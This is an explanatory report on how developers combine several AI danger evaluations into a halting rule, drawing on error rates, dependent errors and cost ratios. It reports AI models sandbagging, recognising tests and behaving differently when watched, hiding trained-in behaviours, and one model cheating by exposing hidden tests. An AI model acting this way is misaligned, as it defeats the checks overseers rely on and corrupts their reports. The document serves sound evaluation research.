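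How often evaluations err together depends on where general capability comes from. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The deep explanation makes shared false alarms more likely, because any improvement raises scores on all the stand-in tests whether or not the dangerous skill has improved. Under the contingent explanation, a model could acquire a dangerous skill through specialised training while general tests showed little change, so tests aimed directly at the skill would matter more. Epoch AI regards the pattern of Claude's strengths as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. To measure the dependence between evaluations' errors directly, a developer would need a large collection of models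 already known to be dangerous or safe, and nobody has one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested, and behaves differently as a result, could go undetected by every evaluation in a suite. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after training. But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the fall.

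Those percentages are not estimates of q, because a model can remark that a scenario looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway, or act on a suspicion that never appears in its written reasoning. To estimate q, a developer would have to know how often a model that is dangerous in real use behaves safely on every test in the suite.

Whether adding tests helps also depends on why the model recognises them. If a few scenarios are crude enough to be obvious, a model that recognises one may not recognise the next, and adding realistic tests will catch it. If the model has become good at recognising tests in general, more tests of the same kind will not help much. The developer would need different evidence, such as from monitoring the model in ordinary use or examining its internal workings.

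The tables in this section keep each test's sensitivity at 0.80, which suits a developer who has measured that figure and wants to know how the misses overlap. But evaluation awareness may add misses that the measured figure left out. If 10% of dangerous models pass every test because they recognize that they are being evaluated, and the rest behave as in the running example, the sensitivity of every rule falls by a tenth. With five tests, the any-failure rule drops from 99.97% to 90%, and the all-failure rule from 33% to 29%. The any-failure rule still catches far more dangerous models, but its miss rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so a developer who trusted the original figure would greatly underestimate the risk of a miss.

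If a model may hold back during evaluations, a pass is weaker evidence of safety. A failure remains about as strong evidence of danger as before, because a safe model has no dangerous capabilities to hide, and knowing it is being tested gives it no reason to fail.

### Which rule each kind of dependence hurts

Shared misses mainly hurt rules that flag a model after only a few failed tests, while shared false alarms mainly hurt rules that require many. The table below uses the five tests from the running example and considers two cases, one in which half of each test's misses are shared by all five (q = 0.10) and one in which half of each test's false alarms are shared by all five (5% of safe models fail every test). Each test's own error rates stay the same.

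| Failures needed | Se, independent | Se, half of misses shared | Sp, independent | Sp, half of false alarms shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.991 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.9995 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.499 | 0.99999 | 0.950 |

Shared misses hurt the any-failure rule most and weaken the case for choosing it over a rule that needs two failures. With half of the misses shared, halting on one failure catches 90.0% of dangerous models and halting on two catches 89.9%, because most dangerous models that escape two tests escape all five. If false alarms are shared as well, raising k from 1 to 2 releases about 2,000 more of the 9,900 safe models and well under one more dangerous model out of 100. These results hold only when the shared cause disables the tests completely. If it only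 weakens the tests, as in the elicitation example, a single failure may be the suite's only sign of danger.

Shared false alarms hurt the all-failure rule most, particularly when few models are dangerous. With independent tests and a 1% prior, 99.7% of models that fail all five are dangerous. If 5% of safe models fail every test, that share drops to 6%, slightly lower than for a model that has failed a single test. Even if only 1% of safe models fail every test, only about a quarter of the halted models are dangerous. WHO's advice on choosing HIV tests guards against the same problem.

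One defence is to count failures by type of test, as some reactors do with their sensors. Suppose a developer runs two benchmarks and two human trials, each with the running example's error rates. If all four are independent, halting at any two failures wrongly stops 5% of safe models. If the two benchmarks always agree with each other, and so do the two trials, each pair gives only one independent result, and the same rule stops 19% of safe models. Requiring at least one failure of each type lowers that to 1%, but it catches only 64% of dangerous models, compared with 96% for any two failures. A developer more worried about misses should therefore halt at a failure of either type.

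## How often danger evaluations are wrong

The tables so far assume that each test has a known sensitivity and specificity. Developers rarely know either figure for a danger evaluation because nobody has a confirmed set of dangerous models, which is also why they can't measure dependence directly. The surest way to confirm that a model can help a novice make a pathogen would be for a novice to make one with its help.

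Even with a set of models confirmed to be dangerous, a small sample would make sensitivity hard to measure precisely. If a test flagged eight of ten dangerous models, its measured sensitivity would be 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.94. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 250 dangerous models. Specificity is easier to measure because plenty of models are almost certainly harmless. But most of those are old or weak, and a test that never flags them may still flag safe models that score close to the threshold.

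### Sensitivity depends on severity

Danger is a matter of degree, so a test doesn't have a single sensitivity. Bova and colleagues build this into their theoretical model. They place dangers on one scale of severity, y, and define r(y) as the rate at which a set of tests detects danger at level y. If the model's true level is y₁ and the danger threshold is y₀, their formula gives:

- Se = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y₀ to y₁

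Sensitivity is therefore zero for a model exactly at the threshold and rises as the model gets more dangerous. If r is constant and the tests catch 80% of models one unit past the threshold, they catch 33% of models a quarter of a unit past it, 55% at half a unit and 96% at two units. A single figure like 0.80 is an average over the dangerous models a developer tests. If a developer often releases small upgrades, most of those models will have only just crossed the threshold, and the tests are most likely to miss them.

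This is early theory, and Bova and colleagues say that putting accurate numbers into it will usually be difficult. It does explain why test difficulty matters, because tests of levels below the threshold add nothing to the integral, however many there are. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of Gemini 1.5, a Google DeepMind researcher said that the company's evaluations were not yet "at threshold", meaning that failing them would not justify drastic action.

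The same talk shows that sensitivity also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. After a few weeks of this work, the team had raised the model's scores by roughly another 30%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it an open question how much elicitation a dangerous capability evaluation needs, since there is always some way to improve a model's performance. A developer who quotes a sensitivity should therefore say how much elicitation it assumes.

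### Models built with something to hide

Researchers lack dangerous models to test on, but they can make models with a known hidden behaviour and check how often a test finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

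The averages combine very different results across training methods and behaviours. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on models trained one way, but the tool gave little or no advantage on models trained another way. The chat-only agent identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs, while an agent that could also read transcripts from an automated auditing program did so in 41. The chat-only agent did better at identifying a hidden concern with animal welfare, with 60 successes to the other agent's 37.

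These figures are not quite sensitivities, because naming a behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Specificity can't be calculated, because every model in the set had a hidden behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that included innocent models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute made five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing, and another team tried to tell which. The second team classified one of the five correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent models, which the first team had designed to look suspicious. With more powerful methods, it got two right. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate error rates from so few models. Catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a sensitivity of anything from 1%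 to 99%.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, recorded how ordinary models answer a benchmark of harmful requests, then looked for models with unlikely patterns of answers. They set the cutoff so that the test flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models, which fixes the specificity at 0.90. At that cutoff it flagged 90% to 97% of runs in which a model had instructions to change its behaviour on selected questions, but only 35% of runs in which it changed its behaviour throughout. A second test, which compares a model with its own past results, flagged 84% of the runs with changes throughout. Together the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. If their errors were independent, they would have caught only about 90% of the runs with changes throughout, but each test is good at detecting what the other misses. The 10% false positive rate is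 for the first test alone, and flagging a model on either test would normally raise it.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary open models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B gave false positives on three, including wrongly saying that it had been trained to underperform on some evaluations. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave false positives on six. A rule that halts a model after any positive answer would have halted both.

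It is hard to know how well these rates carry over to a model that is dangerous by accident. Taylor and colleagues think their deliberately trained sandbaggers may be harder to detect than ones that arise by accident, but that their hidden abilities may also be easier to bring out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their sandbaggers might be easier to catch than a model that schemes, because the sandbaggers were following written instructions.

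### Checking against a costlier test

Another approach is to treat a slower, more careful test as the truth and count how often a quicker one disagrees. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests grade each fix. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on their reviews. If the benchmark were a danger evaluation, this gap would cause false alarms, because a model would look more capable than it was. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had only one attempt and no feedback.

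The reviewers were also an imperfect reference. When METR showed them human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, they accepted only 68%, so METR divided its results by that rate.

Even a very good reference test can mislead when danger is rare. Suppose a developer checks a benchmark with the running example's error rates against a human trial with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, and the two err independently. At a 1% prior, about two-thirds of the models that fail the trial are safe. The benchmark correctly clears most of these safe models, but each one counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity is 0.33 instead of 0.80. At a 30% prior it would be 0.77, so a developer should calibrate on a group that contains plenty of dangerous models. Researchers do this by building dangerous models themselves.

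Developers also tend to check only the positive results. Broemeling calls the resulting distortion verification bias, and his example is mammography, in which women usually get a tissue test only after a positive scan. METR's reviewers likewise saw mostly fixes that had passed. They also checked a small sample of fixes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for one of the problems.

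Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous (a 1% prior), and the trial is perfect. The benchmark flags 107 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If the developer gives the trial to every flagged model and to a random tenth of the 893 others, it can expect to find 8 dangerous models among the flagged and 0.2 among the rest, which makes the benchmark's sensitivity appear to be 98%. Giving each cleared model in the trial a weight of ten corrects this bias on average. But there is an 81% chance that the sample includes neither of the two dangerous models the benchmark missed, in which case the corrected estimate is 100%.

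### Estimating errors with no reference at all

Evaluators can sometimes estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between tests, without knowing which models are dangerous. Three tests have eight possible result patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they give seven independent numbers. If the tests are conditionally independent, there are also seven unknowns, which are the prior, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three tests or a second group of models with a different prior.

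The information comes from how often the tests agree. Let p be the prior and let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. Across all models, the covariance between tests 1 and 2 is then:

- cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

Three tests give three such equations, and combining them gives p(1 − p) × J₁² = cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃. The tests' average failure rates and the frequency of triple failures determine the remaining unknowns, except that swapping the labels "dangerous" and "safe" fits the data equally well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a related method to repeated ratings by a language model. It resolves this ambiguity by assuming that J is positive, meaning that the rater accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. How well the method recovers the true states also depends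 on the size of J, which is 0.70 in the running example and would be 0.40 if sensitivity were 0.50.

The method's estimates depend on conditional independence, because it treats all agreement between tests as a sign of real danger. If a tenth of dangerous models passed every test, the method would count them as safe and put each test's sensitivity at about 0.89 instead of 0.80. Shared false alarms can cause the opposite mistake, where safe models that fail every test are counted as dangerous. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption for language models used as raters, since they share training data and methods, and allows their errors to be related in any way. This gives only a range of possible values, and even the range requires minimum figures for sensitivity and specificity from outside calibration. For danger evaluations, that calibration would require the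 missing set of dangerous models.

Even if danger evaluations erred independently, there would be too few models to estimate their error rates precisely. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) reports simulations with five conditionally independent tests and 300 subjects, in which the intervals were 35 to 41 percentage points wide for sensitivity and 9 to 11 for specificity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their collection of 192 language models as the largest for a study of this type, and presumably few of those models are dangerous.

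### Errors in questions and scoring

Nobody can measure the error rates of a whole danger evaluation, but people can check its parts. The best-documented cases are in coding, which OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on engineers' examination of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the automated tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the problem didn't require, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

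That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could solve every fair problem but had never seen the answers would score around 84%. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 85%, the benchmark would have missed almost every dangerous model.

But the models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the answer looks more capable than it is, so the benchmark overstated capability in some cases and understated it in others. Nobody can say which error was larger for a given model without knowing what it was trained on.

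OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Both reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had marked as suspicious, so the counts are again subject to verification bias, and the true number could be higher.

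Auditors of SWE-Bench Pro disagree about whether its tests more often accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that the most common fault in 100 randomly chosen problems was tests that were too lenient. The data company Datacurve found the reverse, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In Datacurve's sample, SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. These figures are rough, because Datacurve used a language model as the reference and had an interest in promoting its competing benchmark.

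Grading errors on individual tasks shift a model's overall score. With Datacurve's rates, a model that really solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085 = 49%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model passes, and any model that really solves between 50% and 61% will tend to pass too. Running more tasks of the same kind won't help, because the grader's errors would lower the score by the same amount.

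How evaluators score misbehaviour can matter even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that exposed a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had run in the same setup. Its estimate depended on what to do with those attempts:

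| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures to do the task (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

With a danger threshold of 50 hours, the model would pass under the usual method and fail under the other two. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the usual method can miss a real danger, while counting cheats as successes can raise a false alarm. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not close to automating AI research.

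### A benchmark and a laboratory trial that disagree

Evaluations in biology have given conflicting results. By mid-2025, language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. If the benchmarks and the trial are two evaluations of whether a model can help novices do this work, the models failed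 the first and passed the second, so the any-failure rule would halt them and the all-failure rule would release them.

The benchmarks may have given a false alarm. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The trial has some direct evidence for this. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

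The trial may also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The group using language models was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group (P = 0.059).

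Nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four of them with language models. That split is about 0.42 times as likely if the models double the odds of success as it is if they make no difference, and 0.16 times as likely if they triple the odds. Given these likelihood ratios, someone who thought after seeing the benchmarks that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. If the choice were between a tripling and no effect, the chance of a tripling should fall from 50% to 14%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. More participants wouldn't settle whether a moderate effect makes a model dangerous, because that depends on where the threshold is set.

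The models' age also limits the result. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Even if the trial was right about those models, its result is weak evidence about later ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The most likely explanation is that both tests were partly wrong. Benchmark scores above those of experts suggested much more help than novices actually got. The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, which makes it a poor confirmatory test. A developer that halted only if the benchmark score indicated danger and the trial result was significant would catch at most 36% of models that double a novice's odds, however good the benchmark was.

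### The five-test table with weaker tests

Given detection rates like these, which run from about 35% to 97% in the studies of purpose-built models, a sensitivity of 0.80 may be generous. Here is the five-test suite again with each test's sensitivity reduced to 0.50 and its specificity still 0.90. The tests are independent, and 100 of the 10,000 models are dangerous:

| Failures needed (k) | Combined Se, tests at 0.80 | Combined Se, tests at 0.50 | Combined Sp | Dangerous models released, tests at 0.50 | Safe models halted | Share of halted models that are dangerous, tests at 0.50 |
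| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.969 | 0.590 | 3 | 4,054 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.813 | 0.919 | 19 | 806 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 0.991 | 50 | 85 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.188 | 0.9995 | 81 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.031 | 0.99999 | 97 | 0.1 | 97% |

The any-failure rule loses little sensitivity, but the majority rule loses almost half of its own and now catches no more of the dangerous models than a single test. Only the 2-of-5 rule still beats a single test on both measures.

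When the tests are weaker, the best rule halts a release on fewer failures. Suppose a developer would accept 100 false alarms to avoid releasing one dangerous model. With the stronger tests, 3-of-5 is the best rule, because raising the threshold from two failures to three allows the release of about 140 more safe models for each extra dangerous one. With the weaker tests, the same change allows the release of only about 23, so 2-of-5 is best. A developer who would accept 1,000 false alarms would do better with the any-failure rule than with 2-of-5.

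A lone failure is also more worrying when the tests are weak. With a 30% prior, a model that fails one test and passes four has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous if the tests are the stronger ones. With the weaker tests the chance is 17%, because a dangerous model passes half of them and four passes are therefore much less reassuring. A developer who doesn't know which set of figures is right can't tell whether to dismiss the result or investigate it. Both sets could be right for the same suite, because sensitivity rises with severity. The stronger figures could apply to models far past the threshold and the weaker ones to models that have just crossed it.

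## Choosing the rule from the costs of error and the prior probability

All k-of-n rules release a model that passes every evaluation and halt one that fails them all. They differ only on discordant results, where a model fails some tests and passes others. With two tests, the only discordant result is a single failure. With five, the model can fail one to four tests, and the developer has to find the smallest number of failures at which halting does less harm than deploying.

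### The condition for halting

Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous once the results are in. Deploying it loses, on average, P times the loss from releasing a dangerous model. Halting it loses 1 − P times the loss from holding back a safe one. Call the first of these losses divided by the second the cost ratio. Halting is then better whenever the odds of danger, P/(1 − P), multiplied by the cost ratio exceed 1. Since the odds after testing are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the results, the developer should halt when:

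- Prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio > 1

If the n tests are independent and have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the likelihood ratio for k failures is (Se/(1 − Sp))ᵏ × ((1 − Se)/Sp)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In the running example, each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 8 and each pass multiplies them by 2/9.

With two tests, one failure and one pass give 8 × 2/9 = 1.78. At a 1% prior the odds are 1 to 99, so halting is right if the cost ratio exceeds 99/1.78, or about 56. Below that the all-failure rule is better, and above it the any-failure rule is. With five tests, the cost ratio that justifies halting is:

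| Failures out of five | Likelihood ratio | 1% prior | 10% prior | 30% prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 183,000 | 16,600 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 5,070 | 461 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 141 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 910 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

A developer with a 1% prior who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one should therefore halt on two or more failures. The any-failure rule is best only if the cost ratio is between 5,070 and 183,000. Above 183,000, even five clean results don't justify deployment.

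One failure out of five is evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would usually fail more. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) finds the same effect inside a single benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, exactly one harmful answer cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about seven. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises those odds by a factor of about 1.5.

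Kaur also derives the halting condition and applies it to a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. That regulator should accept only results with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. In the running example, five clean results meet this standard but results with a single failure don't, so the regulator should use the any-failure rule. With a 1% prior, the same regulator should wait for three failures before halting. The prior odds and the ratio of the two harms matter only through their product, so two people who agree on how bad each error is can still want different rules if their priors differ.

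The condition also gives the best k for a suite of any size. In the running example, the developer should halt when k exceeds 0.42n − 0.28 × ln(prior odds × cost ratio). As the suite grows, the share of failures that justifies halting approaches 42% whatever the cost ratio. A tenfold rise in the cost ratio lowers the required count by only about 0.64 of a failure. Each extra test multiplies the cost ratio needed to justify the any-failure rule by 4.5, and with ten tests that ratio is about 9.4 million.

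These results depend heavily on specificity. If each test had a specificity of 0.999, one failure out of five would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and would justify halting at a cost ratio of 77. Tests in which a model carries out the dangerous task may come close to this specificity. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output evaluators can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, no matter how many other prompts failed to elicit it.

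When tests differ in quality, each has its own likelihood ratio, and the developer multiplies them. According to *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Chair and Varshney derived the resulting rule for sensors that report only yes or no. In the earlier suite of two benchmarks and a better human trial, the trial has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. At a 1% prior and a cost ratio between 30 and 42, the best rule is to halt on any two failures. Between 42 and about 1,090, the best rule is to halt if the trial fails or both benchmarks fail. Above 1,090, any failure should halt the model.

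### Different dangers and dependent errors

The formula counts a pass on one test as evidence against a danger that another test found, which is wrong if the tests cover different dangers. Suppose a developer has one test for each of five dangers, each danger has a prior of 1%, and the model fails only the cyber test. The four passes are not evidence about the cyber danger, so the likelihood ratio is 8, not 0.02. Halting is right if the cost ratio exceeds about 12, compared with 5,070 if all five tests covered the same danger.

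Each danger also needs its own prior and cost ratio, since helping with fraud and helping with a pandemic would do very different amounts of harm. But the developer halts the model as a whole, so the risks add up. Suppose a model takes five tests in each of three areas and fails two in every area. The results in any one area justify halting only if the cost ratio is at least 141. The results in all three together justify it at a ratio of about 46, but a rule that requires three failures in one area would release the model.

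Regulators have faced this problem with rocket launches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the US aerospace industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later switched to a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and almost none from the other hazards would break the old debris limit but meet the new combined limit.

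Dependence between tests of the same danger changes the likelihood ratios, sometimes a lot. In the earlier example of poor elicitation, one dangerous model in five has only a 40% chance of failing each test. These models often fail just one of the five tests, so a single failure justifies halting once the cost ratio reaches about 620, instead of 5,070.

A shared cause can also hide the danger completely. Suppose 10% of dangerous models pass every test because they recognise that they are being tested. A single failure shows that a model is not one of them. Halting after one failure is then justified only if the cost ratio is at least about 53,000, while halting after no failures is justified from about 585. A model with no failures is therefore more likely to be dangerous than a model with one, and no rule that halts at a minimum number of failures can account for this.

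*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a general solution for sensors by adding correlations of every order (between pairs of sensors, between triples and so on) to Chair and Varshney's rule. Using it requires estimates of all those correlations, which nobody has for danger evaluations. But ignoring the correlations can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a set of research papers that each give some evidence that a future AI agent isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Scheming looks unlikely if the papers are treated as independent, but their uncertainties are correlated, so an overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper is right.

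### Net benefit

The halting condition says what to do with a result but not whether the tests were worth running. Böttcher and Felder answer both questions with the incremental net benefit of a test, which is how much better off the decision-maker is, on average, with the test than without it. In terms of danger evaluations, let b be the loss that halting a dangerous model avoids and l the loss from halting a safe one, so that b/l is the cost ratio. For a prior p, the net benefit is:

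- If the developer would otherwise deploy: p × Se × b − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) × l − cost of testing
- If the developer would otherwise halt: (1 − p) × Sp × l − p(1 − Se) × b − cost of testing

Se and Sp can describe one test or a whole suite. Böttcher and Felder trace the first line, without the testing cost, to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the value of tornado forecasts.

With two tests from the running example, a 1% prior, and a cost per test of 1% of l, the best plan changes with the cost ratio as follows:

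| Cost ratio | Best plan |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.3 | Deploy without testing |
| 3.3 to 55 | Test, and halt only if both tests fail |
| 55 to 61 | Run one test and follow it |
| 61 to about 1,960 | Test, and halt if either test fails |
| Above 1,960 | Halt without testing |

The last row assumes no more tests are available. A developer with such a high cost ratio would normally add tests until a clean result could change the decision.

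Böttcher and Felder apply the method to prostate cancer. One blood test, based on the proportion of a protein called PSA that circulates freely, has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.40. Another measures a protein called hK2 and has a sensitivity of 0.51 and a specificity of 0.78. They assume that each costs 1% of the benefit of treating a man with cancer, and that this benefit is 2.85 times the loss from treating a healthy man. The best plan then depends on the probability of cancer before testing:

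| Probability of cancer | Best plan |
| --- | --- |
| Below 12% | Neither test nor treat |
| 12% to 27% | Run hK2, then PSA if positive; treat if both are positive |
| 27% to 44% | Run PSA alone |
| 44% to 63% | Run PSA, then hK2 if negative; treat if either is positive |
| Above 63% | Treat without testing |

The best plan moves from believing the negative to believing the positive as the disease becomes more likely. It moves the same way if the probability stays at 26% and the benefit of treatment rises relative to the harm. Requiring both tests to be positive is best up to a benefit-to-harm ratio of 2.85, using PSA alone is best up to 7.33, and acting on either positive is best up to about 8. Above that, treating without testing is best.

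PSA alone is never the most accurate option, since a mix of other rules would do at least as well on both error rates. It is still the best choice in the middle of the range, where the second test adds too little to be worth doing. Even at 75, German men have at most a 6.7% chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years, so at a ratio of 2.85 none of them should have the tests. For older men, requiring both tests to be positive becomes worthwhile only if the ratio exceeds 10, and PSA alone only if it is at least 24.

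Böttcher and colleagues recommend the all-failure rule, run in series, when a disease is rare, because most errors are then false positives. This choice minimises the number of tests and maximises the share of positive verdicts that are correct, but it doesn't account for how bad each error is. In the running example, danger is rare, but with two tests the any-failure rule is still better once the cost ratio passes 56.

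### How many approvals a project needs

Economists have studied the same choice in firms. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyse a committee that accepts a project if at least a set number of members approve it. Members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. An approval corresponds to a clean evaluation, so requiring unanimous approval is the any-failure rule, and requiring only one approval is the all-failure rule.

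Their optimal number of approvals depends on β, which they define as the odds that a project is bad multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a bad project to the profit from a good one. For danger evaluations, this is the prior odds times the cost ratio. If β is 1 and members make both kinds of error equally often, a simple majority is best. If bad projects are more likely or lose more money, β rises and so does the optimal number of approvals.

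The best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the committee, by less than one for each new member but by more than half if members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. In the running example, tests miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, so each extra test raises the best number of clean results to require by about 0.58. A developer who keeps requiring unanimity as the suite grows therefore becomes stricter, even if the costs of error haven't changed.

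Sah and Stiglitz also consider delay. If members evaluate a project one after another and all must approve, good projects wait longest because an accepted project has to go through everyone. If one approval is enough, most good projects are accepted after the first evaluation. The any-failure rule for AI models is like the first case. If a developer runs five tests in series, every model it releases must wait for all five, and the developer saves on average less than one test per model, so running the tests at the same time is usually better.

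The firm could also use a more complex structure, such as two subcommittees that must both approve. In principle this can't do worse than a single committee, because the firm could always leave one subcommittee empty. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that firms may still prefer simple structures because a complex one designed for one set of projects may do badly when the projects change. Similarly, a rule that a developer tunes to one generation of models may do badly on the next.

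### Investigating first, or deploying with safeguards

So far the developer could only deploy or halt. Often the developer can respond to a first failure with something less drastic than halting, which changes the best rule considerably.

Suppose that after the five tests the developer can run the human trial described above, whose errors are independent of theirs. The trial costs 2% as much as halting a safe model, mostly because of the delay. If the model fails the trial, the developer halts it, and otherwise releases it. At a 1% prior, the net-benefit formula gives the following cost ratios for each action:

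| Failures out of five | Deploy at once | Run the trial | Halt at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | below 7,700 | 7,700 to 3.5 million | above 3.5 million |
| 1 | below 214 | 214 to 97,000 | above 97,000 |
| 2 | below 6 | 6 to 2,700 | above 2,700 |
| 3 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 75 | above 75 |
| 4 | below 0.03 | 0.03 to 1.7 | above 1.7 |

One failure justifies a trial once the cost ratio reaches 214, but it justifies halting without a trial only once the ratio reaches 5,070. The any-failure rule is therefore much easier to defend as a trigger for investigation than for halting.

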